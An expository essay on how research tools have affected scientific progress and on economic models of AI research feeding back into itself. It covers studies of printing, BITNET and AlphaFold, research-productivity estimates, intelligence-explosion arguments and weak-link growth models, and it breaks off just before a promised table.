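Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that didn't. The two groups had grown at about the same rate during the previous century. According to his summary, the cities with a press grew 60% faster than the others between 1500 and 1600. After he controlled for features such as ports, universities and political status, having a press was associated with a population about 21% larger by 1600.

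Printers might have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to check. In the early decades few people outside Mainz knew how to cast movable type, so presses spread outwards from there. A city's distance from Mainz predicted how early it got a press but not how fast it had grown beforehand. Estimates based on distance also showed a very large effect on growth.

Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that presses did not slow growth in cities without them. This assumption is important because more people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. A press that drew merchants away from the next town would make one city larger without making Europe richer. Dittmar argues that this did not happen on a significant scale.

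Dittmar's study of printing measures how well places did, not the output of individual scholars or the pace of any science. Printed arithmetic textbooks taught young merchants to work out interest, profit shares and exchange rates, and manuals spread double-entry bookkeeping. Port cities with presses gained the most. Dittmar thinks printing probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which tended to travel with skilled workers. He also reports that economists had found no effect of printing on the productivity or income per person of whole economies. They found none from computers either until the mid-1990s. A research tool can therefore transform the places that adopt it and still be hard to see in national figures.

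### Computer networks and collaboration

BITNET, an early academic network, gave American universities email and file transfer during the 1980s. Two joined in May 1981, and 225 had joined by 1990. In *Restructuring Research* (2006, final version 2008), Agrawal and Goldfarb used the different joining dates to study 270 universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals. Among all possible pairs of these universities, they compared those in which both had joined with those in which at least one had not.

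Two universities became about 40% more likely to publish a paper together in a given year once both had joined the network. The rate did not rise before they joined, or when only one had joined, which makes it more likely that the network caused the increase. The increase was largest, at 133%, for pairs of a top university and a middle-ranking one, especially when the two were close together. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide up the work. For example, a well-funded laboratory could run an experiment and send the data to a less wealthy university nearby for analysis.

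These percentages start from a very low base, since an average pair had roughly a one in 750 chance of collaborating in any year. BITNET also had little effect on the number of papers in the seven journals, so if a middle-ranking university published more in them, another institution had to publish less. Agrawal and Goldfarb therefore say they can't tell whether the network made research more productive overall. They measured who took part in research and with whom, and both could change greatly without the field advancing any faster.

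*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) counts patents, which avoids the problem of fixed journal space. It found that inventors with links to a university patented substantially more after the university joined BITNET, mostly in new teams. This is better evidence that the network led to additional inventions. However, the study still measures the output of the connected inventors, and patent counts don't measure whether a technology improved faster.

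### Tools that automate part of the work

BITNET helped researchers communicate, but some tools take over a research task. In November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for its Xbox games console, and hobbyists quickly worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers. Researchers who studied human movement had needed expensive equipment and a lot of their own programming to track a moving body. Kinect could do much of this work for them.

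Microsoft designed the Kinect motion sensor for games, but researchers also began using it in laboratories. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis (2020) used its unexpected arrival to study how automation affects research. They found that computer scientists and electrical engineers produced more work after Kinect appeared and moved further from their earlier topics. The effect was stronger among people who had never worked on motion sensing, so Kinect made the field easier to enter as well as to work in. The study follows individual researchers and the variety of their topics, so the rise in output could include many minor papers.

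AlphaFold automated a harder task, finding the shape of a protein, which could previously take a biologist months or years of laboratory work. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, reported that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures than they otherwise would have. Good predictions help biologists interpret their measurements and concentrate on proteins that the program predicts badly, so they can lead to more experiments rather than make them unnecessary.

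A gain of 40% is large for one tool, but it is far smaller than the speedup in the task that AlphaFold automated. The rest of the work, from choosing a protein to purifying it and testing what it does, continued at roughly its old speed. The figure also covers only laboratories that chose to use AlphaFold, and they may have been improving anyway. It measures their output, and it will take much longer to find out whether biologists now understand disease faster.

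The largest study of AI in science compares its effects on individual scientists with its effects on whole fields. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became team leaders more than a year earlier. However, research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and later papers that built on the same work engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that scientists are moving towards problems with plenty of data, where AI works best.

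Much of the threefold gap may reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists in well-funded groups probably do so first. The study also covers several decades, and most of the AI in it was much weaker than the systems of 2026. Even so, its results show why adding up individual gains doesn't measure a field's progress. If a tool draws many people to the same problems, each of them can publish more while the field learns less from each additional paper.

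Language models may widen this gap, since they make papers easier to write. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) estimated from the wording of abstracts when researchers had begun to use such models. Those researchers then posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. Polished writing used to be a sign of good work, but among papers written with AI, more complex language was associated with a lower chance of publication. Paper counts have therefore become an even less reliable measure of discovery.

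### More researchers for the same rate of progress

To learn whether whole fields sped up, researchers can compare a field's progress with the effort that went into it. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. An organisation that spends $10 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 therefore counts as 100 researchers, even if it spends part of the money on equipment.

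| Measure of progress | Period | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Newly approved types of drug | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Research productivity in chipmaking fell by almost 7% a year, so it halved every decade. For the whole US economy, it fell by about 5% a year and halved about every 13 years. The economy-wide fall is larger than the growth in research effort because growth in total factor productivity also slowed. Bloom and colleagues found broadly similar declines in research productivity for crop yields.

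In 1998, Hanson wondered how the number of hardware researchers compared with the speed of progress, and these figures provide part of the answer. They are also evidence against the view that each doubling under Moore's law took a fixed amount of human thought. The implications for machines that improve themselves depend on how much each improvement adds to their ability to do research.

The results depend on treating constant percentage growth as constant progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip added a few thousand transistors in 1971 and billions in 2014, so research productivity rose greatly if measured by transistors added per researcher. Progress in chips is usually measured in percentages because a given percentage improvement tends to matter about equally to users, whatever the starting point. The choice matters less for total factor productivity. If total factor productivity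 grows by a constant amount each year, as Philippon argues, research productivity still fell about as much as research effort rose.

The decline in research productivity could mean that research tools never helped much, so more people were needed as problems became harder. It could also mean that tools helped a great deal but problems became harder even faster. If engineers in 2014 worked at the same speed as those of 1971 on the same problem, each doubling had become 18 times as hard. If better tools made them ten times as fast, each doubling had become 180 times as hard. Bloom and colleagues' data fit both cases equally well, because research productivity combines the power of the tools with the difficulty of the problems.

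One way to separate the two readings is to give a new tool to only some of the researchers working on the same problems at the same time. The studies of BITNET and Kinect come close to this, and both found a benefit. Another way is to give modern engineers an old problem. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and a student with modern design software could probably lay out something similar fairly quickly. This supports the second reading, though the student also benefits from 50 years of published knowledge. However, no natural experiment has shown a single tool making a field ten times as fast, so a speedup that large would have to come from many tools together.

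Tools may also cause some of the difficulty. Researchers use a new tool first on the problems where it helps most, so it is less useful for the problems that remain. If so, each tool brings a burst of discoveries before progress slows again, and a field needs a steady supply of new tools to keep its usual pace.

If tools helped little because people still had to do most of the thinking, Yudkowsky's weak conclusion holds. If tools helped greatly but research became harder even faster, automated researchers will face the same rising difficulty and will need to improve quickly enough to outpace it. The experiments support some mixture of these two readings. Tools seem to have raised their users' output by tens of percent in many cases, while the effort needed for steady progress rose many times over.

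The contrast between computing power and productivity is even greater. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, assuming it doubled every two years. American total factor productivity grew roughly 1% a year in that period, or only about 1.5-fold in total. Amdahl's law may explain part of the gap. If calculation took up 30% of a research project in 1971, making it instantaneous would speed up the project only 1.4-fold. Computers did more than this, because scientists began to run simulations that nobody would have attempted by hand.

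### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, considers science the best available model for self-improving AI. Scientific discoveries lead to better instruments, theories and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. He argues that if such feedback led to explosive growth, science should already have grown explosively. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) noted that the number of scientists had doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and grown about tenfold every 50 years after that. Yet in his judgement physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but the algorithms available to programmers were only a few times better.

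Chollet explained this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random amount of effort required. Researchers take turns choosing the most important set of remaining discoveries they can make with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries total 801 points of importance, the second's 310 and the third's 246. The total falls by 61% and then by only 21%, so the decline isn't exponential as Chollet says, because an exponential decline would have the same percentage drop each time. The decline also follows from his assumptions that the pool of discoveries is finite, that researchers take the best ones first, and that no discovery reduces the effort later ones require.

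Chollet then applied the idea to an AI system that researches AI. Each discovery makes the system faster but is less important than the last by a constant factor. The total speedup therefore approaches a limit while the discoveries become less important, so progress falls towards zero. He grants that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. His model shows that a self-improving system can stall, but it gives no reason to think AI research is already near that point.

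In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argued that people's problem-solving ability resides mostly in "our external, collective tools", and that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He concluded that the loop of self-improvement had been running for a long time and that better brains would not change it much. He also called modern scientific progress "measurably linear".

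The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that a graph of world output refutes the claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially. But world output rises when there are more people and machines, whereas Chollet was judging the importance of discoveries. Both sides can be partly right, because Bloom and colleagues' figures show that output can grow by a steady percentage while each researcher contributes less and less to that growth.

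MIRI broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human institutions, which it expects a single AI system to do without. It adds that brains can't expand to hold everything a field has learned, and that every newborn has to start from scratch, whereas people can copy what a machine knows. The point about learning is strong, because a scientist may spend 25 years in education and then work for only 40. The point about institutions is weaker. Waste could explain some of the fall in research productivity, but chipmakers compete fiercely and have good reason to cut waste, so it is hard to believe that they became 18 times as wasteful.

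The reply also includes a thought experiment about bottlenecks. If AI researchers had computers 1,000 times as fast, their field might advance at most five times as fast. If their brains ran 1,000 times as fast instead, it might advance 50 times as fast, even though their experiments would have to be smaller. Both numbers are guesses, and they don't fit a project that divides its time between thinking and computing in fixed shares. A 50-fold gain would require thinking to take up 98% of the time, so faster computers could save almost nothing. The guesses make sense only if researchers would change their plans to suit whichever resource became plentiful. They still illustrate the main disagreement, because Chollet's claim implies that faster brains would make little difference.

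In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that machines designing machines would be a much smaller change than people expect. Advanced tools have always helped to build the next generation of tools, and computers already perform design calculations that no human could. In his view, human ingenuity is one component, with many roles, in a huge system of tools. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Faster chips let Intel run better simulations and hand more of each design to software, which helps it make faster chips. Yet Intel's growth kept slowing as the company got larger.

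Damien Sullivan had made a similar point about chip designers in 1998. Naam's evidence adds less than it seems to, because he measures growth by quantities such as revenue and staff. A company's sales can slow because most potential customers already have its product, even if its engineers are getting better. The rise in research effort behind Moore's law is more relevant. Intel's loop depended on human researchers, whom the company could add only by hiring, and chipmakers needed many times more of them just to keep the pace steady.

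Vinding's stronger argument is that if human designers were no longer the bottleneck, other bottlenecks would soon appear. He writes that even a million times as many software designers would run into limits on hardware production and energy, and that overcoming those limits would take work across the whole economy.

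## Models of AI research that feeds back into itself

Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold while the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. If the chips had done the research, the supply of researchers could have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work, so the rise in effort does not rule out machines that speed up their own improvement. Economists model this possibility by measuring how much progress a field has got from each increase in research, then calculating what would happen if that progress supplied more researchers. Because these models use a measured return instead of extending past growth, they can predict acceleration even in a field that has long progressed steadily.

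### The idea equation

Most of the models adapt an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

*dA*/*dt* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, and *dA*/*dt* is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ determines how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.

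The last symbol, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each 1% improvement takes twice as much work once technology has doubled. In Kremer's model of population growth, λ is 1 and β is 0.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). This rate stays constant only if the extra researchers exactly offset the rising difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. For a field that has grown steadily, it follows that

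growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort = λ / β

The returns to research effort are the number of times a technology's quality doubles for each doubling of the total research put into it. Self-improvement accelerates only if this number is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research behind it, AI that automates the research should improve ever more quickly.

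To see why, let AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of AI software, which is now the technology being improved. Putting *L* = *C* × *A* into the equation gives

*dA*/*dt* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β). With computing power fixed, growth speeds up as *A* rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

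Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ / β. Both equal 1 at the point where growth starts to accelerate, so readers comparing the papers can easily miss the difference. But if λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.8 and the ratio is 5.

### Two worked examples

If AI systems take over software research when efficiency is doubling every 12 months, and computing power then stops growing, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ − β is 0.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% each time, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. The doublings take 12 months, 10.4, 9.1 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 93 months. If λ − β is −0.2, progress slows but never stops, and the doublings take 12 months, 13.8, 15.8 and so on.

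The table shows how many months efficiency takes to reach each multiple of its starting value.

| Efficiency (start = 1) | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| 1,024 | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| About 1 million | 87 | 240 | 1,211 |

After two doublings of software efficiency, the accelerating and slowing cases are less than four months apart, and nobody measures efficiency precisely enough to detect that gap with confidence. The gap grows to more than 90 years by the time efficiency has risen a million-fold.

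The table also starts every case at the same speed, so it omits the immediate speed-up that would probably come from replacing a few thousand people with the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes one month and returns are only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. Progress could therefore be extraordinarily fast for a year even if self-improvement fizzles in the sense of these models.

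The ratio λ / β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. With a ratio of 1.4, a process whose first doubling takes 12 months reaches its asymptote after about 67 months if λ is 1, but after about 208 months if λ is 0.3 because AI researchers often duplicate one another's work. Data on steady growth reveal only the ratio, so people who agree on the data can still disagree widely about dates.

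### Chips and the whole economy

Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and his colleagues estimated β for several fields, including about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. The ratio, 4.2 / 21.5, is roughly 0.2, which matches the estimate for chips. For the economy, research productivity fell about 5% a year. With a β of 3.1, that implies total factor productivity growth of about 1.6% a year, which is reasonable for the 1930s to the 2000s.

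In chips, λ − β is 0.8 and returns are about 5, so if each doubling in transistors also doubled the number of researchers, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. In the whole economy, λ − β is −2.1 and returns are about 0.3, so each doubling in productivity would take more than four times as long as the last, even if the number of researchers also doubled each time.

The chip estimate bears on the 1998 argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson was right that Yudkowsky's 36-month calculation ignored the growing number of hardware researchers. But with a β of 0.2, each doubling takes only about 15% more work than the last, and the calculation still reaches infinity after about 42 months. The calculation is weaker in assuming that faster thinking could replace everything chipmakers spend on research, including equipment and test production.

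How the measured progress contributes to research also matters. Doubling computing power can allow roughly twice as many copies of an AI researcher to run, but doubling total factor productivity doesn't directly imply a similar increase in research capacity. AI software is closer to chips in this respect, though its returns aren't necessarily as high.

### Estimates for AI software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, studied this question in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Forethought reports Epoch's estimates of returns for five kinds of software. For computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, the median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The only central estimate below 1 was 0.8, for chess programs. The others were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how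 efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives new estimates for three fields, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate and were the only field whose entire 90% range, about 1.1 to 3.2, was above 1. Another field's range was 0.4 to 2.7.

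Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's own inputs after November 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. Research input therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which implies returns of about 0.95. This is about half the highest estimate from paper counts, though both describe language models. By their calculation, if computing power for experiments stayed fixed, all their estimates would fall to about a third of their values, below 1 in every case.

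Chan and colleagues average the three estimates based on papers and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means each researcher becomes more productive as the number of researchers grows, whereas Ord, following Jones, takes λ to be at most 1. With the same ratio of λ to β, the 17 months becomes about 23 if λ is 1 and about 44 if λ is 0.5. On the other hand, the calculation starts at the pace people had reached, so it leaves out any sudden gain from automation.

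The data have more serious problems than their wide ranges suggest. A count of language papers omits ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision research. A measure based on one company omits the academic work that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think that academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than company inputs, so including them would raise the estimated returns.

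Another bias probably has the opposite effect. Computing power grew enormously while researchers were making these software improvements, and some of the improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. The estimates may therefore count gains that depended on more chips as software gains. Chan and colleagues conclude that returns would be lower if computing power grew slowly or not at all, as it would in a software-only explosion.

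The estimates also measure the computing needed to train a system of a given ability, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. Nobody knows whether returns are similar for training and running. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true figure could be higher.

Finally, the ratio of growth rates measures returns only when a field is growing steadily, which economists call a balanced growth path. An intelligence explosion would be far from such a path, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns off that path among its open problems. Jones built his equation for an economy in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, not one in which the research workforce grows a hundredfold in months. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough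 researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of software limits how much extra researchers can add at once, but this version is harder to estimate from data.

The evidence makes returns above 1 plausible for AI software but doesn't establish them. The estimates based on papers lean towards acceleration, the one based on OpenAI's inputs is very close to 1, and the slow growth of computing power in a software-only explosion would lower all of them.

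### Software, chips and money in one model

Besides improving its own software, AI could design better chips and generate income to pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output can finance more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

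Two feedback loops can accelerate growth together even if neither could alone. Suppose, as a simplified case, that returns are 0.7 in software and 0.5 in chip design, so growth would slow if AI improved only one of them. Doubling total research in both gives 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Research labour is computing power times efficiency, so it doubles 1.2 times, and growth accelerates. An estimate below 1 for software therefore does not rule out acceleration if AI also improves chip design.

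In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They found that tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if automation spreads quickly enough. The simulation assumes that recent trends reflect stable returns, but the data leave this uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists another open problem, which is how to estimate the acceleration condition once the economic loop is included.

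Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives informed guesses of the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The last figure is presumably the highest because building another chip factory takes fewer new ideas than inventing a better chip. But factories take years to build, so the chip production loop is also among the slowest.

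Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Tom Davidson co-wrote the 2025 Forethought analysis, the 2026 network model, and Chan and colleagues' paper. Anton Korinek co-wrote the last two, and Eth also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper. All of the papers use some form of Jones's equation, so they would share any mistake in it.

### Thorstad's objection

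In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad says that arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He accepts that AI systems might avoid one cause of falling research productivity, the effort of learning what earlier researchers found, but the easy discoveries would still run out. He argues that even a small rise in difficulty would compound over many rounds of self-improvement until it slowed growth substantially.

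Jones's equation already includes this effect as β, and the supply of researchers also compounds. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8 in the accelerating example above, then after ten doublings each 1% improvement takes about 256 times as much research as at the start, but there is 1,024 times as much labour to do it. Rising difficulty prevents acceleration only if it outpaces the growth in labour. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for a singularity allow for falling research productivity. His examples show that β is above zero in many fields, but they don't show that it exceeds λ in AI software.

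Thorstad is more critical of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used Moore's law to argue for an explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom supposed that engineers had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If AI systems then supplied effort in proportion to their own capacity, growth would be hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen 18-fold. This correction barely changes the conclusion for chips, because it raises β only from 0 to about 0.2.

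Thorstad's other, more damaging criticism of this calculation is that doubling a chip's capacity need not double anything that would help an AI system do research. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he finds it absurd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, although the chess and Go results partly reflect the Elo scale used to measure skill.

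The newer models avoid part of this problem by measuring efficiency. If software needs half as much computing power to do the same work, a company can run twice as many copies, and nobody has to estimate how much more intelligent the system has become. But these models leave out gains in intelligence. Ord calls the growth they describe a "labour explosion" and thinks it gives a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. A gain in intelligence might be worth far more than the same percentage gain in numbers, or be much harder to obtain, and there is hardly any data on either.

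Thorstad also argues that returns at one moment are weak evidence of returns over a long period. Chalmers had supported the idea of self-improvement by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A modest difference in design ability seemed to be enough to produce a computer instead of nothing. Thorstad calls this a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The same problem affects every measurement of returns to AI research. Chan and colleagues agree that returns must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

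Part of the disagreement is about what would count as an explosion. The hypothesis Thorstad rejects involves machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chan and colleagues are concerned with any acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months, which could begin and end well below that level of intelligence. Diminishing returns are a much stronger reason to doubt that machines will reach that level than to doubt that such an acceleration will occur.

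### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In most of these models, growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens because the models make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of *A*, so any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic. If the rate is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth is faster than any exponential but *A* is finite at every date. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the work of the others, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

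Ord's more important result concerns time. The equations assume that each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a developer has to build and test a better system before it can help produce its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, a term that biologists also use for populations and physicists use for nuclear chain reactions.

In an extreme case, a system starts with an ability of 1 and improves at a yearly rate equal to the square of its ability. With continuous feedback, its ability would reach infinity after one year. If each generation takes a year instead, ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but no rate of improvement can produce a singularity if generations have a fixed length, because only finitely many of them fit into any finite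 period.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If generations take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, halving each time, they all fit into 24 months. If they take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n*, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. The first ten take about 35 months and the first thousand take about 90.

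The total gain must also grow without limit, but the gain per generation doesn't have to increase. In the 24-month series, a system that gains one point of ability per generation would reach infinite ability, whereas in the 12/*n* series, a system could multiply its ability by a larger factor each generation and still never reach it. The speed explosion that Chalmers describes meets both conditions, because each doubling of processor speed halves the time until the next. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep shortening real generations in this way.

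In the example with an asymptote at 93 months, efficiency is doubling every three months by month 70, after ten doublings. If each new generation takes at least three months, growth can't follow the equation for the remaining 23 months, because the equation requires doublings at ever shorter intervals. Davidson and colleagues' six-year singularity has the same problem, since no process with a minimum generation time can reach infinity in finite time. Growth could still be extremely fast, since a system that doubled its efficiency every three months would become 16 times as efficient in a year.

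In the sequence Ord considers plausible, AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the work, each generation takes less time to develop, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once development time can't fall much further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the system approaches a limit. This resembles Hanson's sequence of growth modes more than a hyperbola, though Ord derives it from the mechanics of AI research rather than from economic history.

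Measurements can't easily show which of these courses AI is following. A measure of AI ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, even though it might look as if a singularity was coming. According to Ord, returns measured over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because that depends on how returns and generation times behave over the whole course of growth. He still treats returns above 1 as some evidence for a singularity.

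Some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, when a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite. But its accuracy on those tasks has only risen to 100%, and it may be no better at anything else.

Few people in this debate expect infinite intelligence, so ruling it out has limited practical importance. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. The generation time is more useful for estimating how long an acceleration could last and how fast progress would be when it ended.

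### What sets the generation time

Different parts of AI development have very different generation times. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, in seconds. Designing a better process for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops can repeat many times a day. But rewriting a scaffold doesn't change the model itself, and Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

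The main delay in producing a new generation of models is the training run, which takes three months or more. Chan and colleagues note that developers can use an improved system for research almost immediately. Better chips take longer to arrive because companies have to manufacture them and build the data centres. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

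Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten training runs and experiments as well, which would let the loop keep speeding up. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company that trains a model in three months can either train an equally capable one in half the time or spend the same three months on a more capable one. Five doublings used only for speed would cut the run to about three days without making the model any more capable. Developers have usually preferred the more capable model, and as long as they do, generation times will fall more slowly than efficiency rises.

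## Models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Research, like the rest of the economy, consists of many tasks, and machines may take over most of them while people still do the others. Most models in which AI research feeds back into itself instead treat research as a single activity that AI either does or doesn't do. A weak link is a necessary task that stays slow and so limits the output of the whole. Economists who build their models around weak links make the strongest case that past automation predicts the effects of AI. They can explain why growth stayed near 2% while computers improved enormously, and they expect weak links to limit AI's effect on growth in the same way for as long as essential tasks depend on people.

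### Unlimited software

Conversable Economist traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. Better engines would not have prevented the explosion. The accident partly inspired the "O-ring" theory of production, which Michael Kremer published in 1993.

Economists describe such dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, a business can manage with very little of one task as long as it has plenty of the others. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks with a standard formula:

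*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

*Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*. When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the sum is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum. Suppose σ is 0.5 and there are two tasks, each with an output of 100. The formula becomes 1/*Y* = 1/100 + 1/100, and total output is 50. Doubling one task's output raises the total to about 67. Making that task's output infinite raises the total only to 100, the other task's output. The formula applies the arithmetic of Amdahl's law to a whole economy instead of one project.

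If AI makes some tasks unlimited and free, and those tasks account for a share *s* of total spending, the economy becomes (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times as large. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% larger (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). The calculation leaves out anything new that people might invent with the software.

The table shows how many times larger the economy would become if AI made different groups of tasks unlimited.

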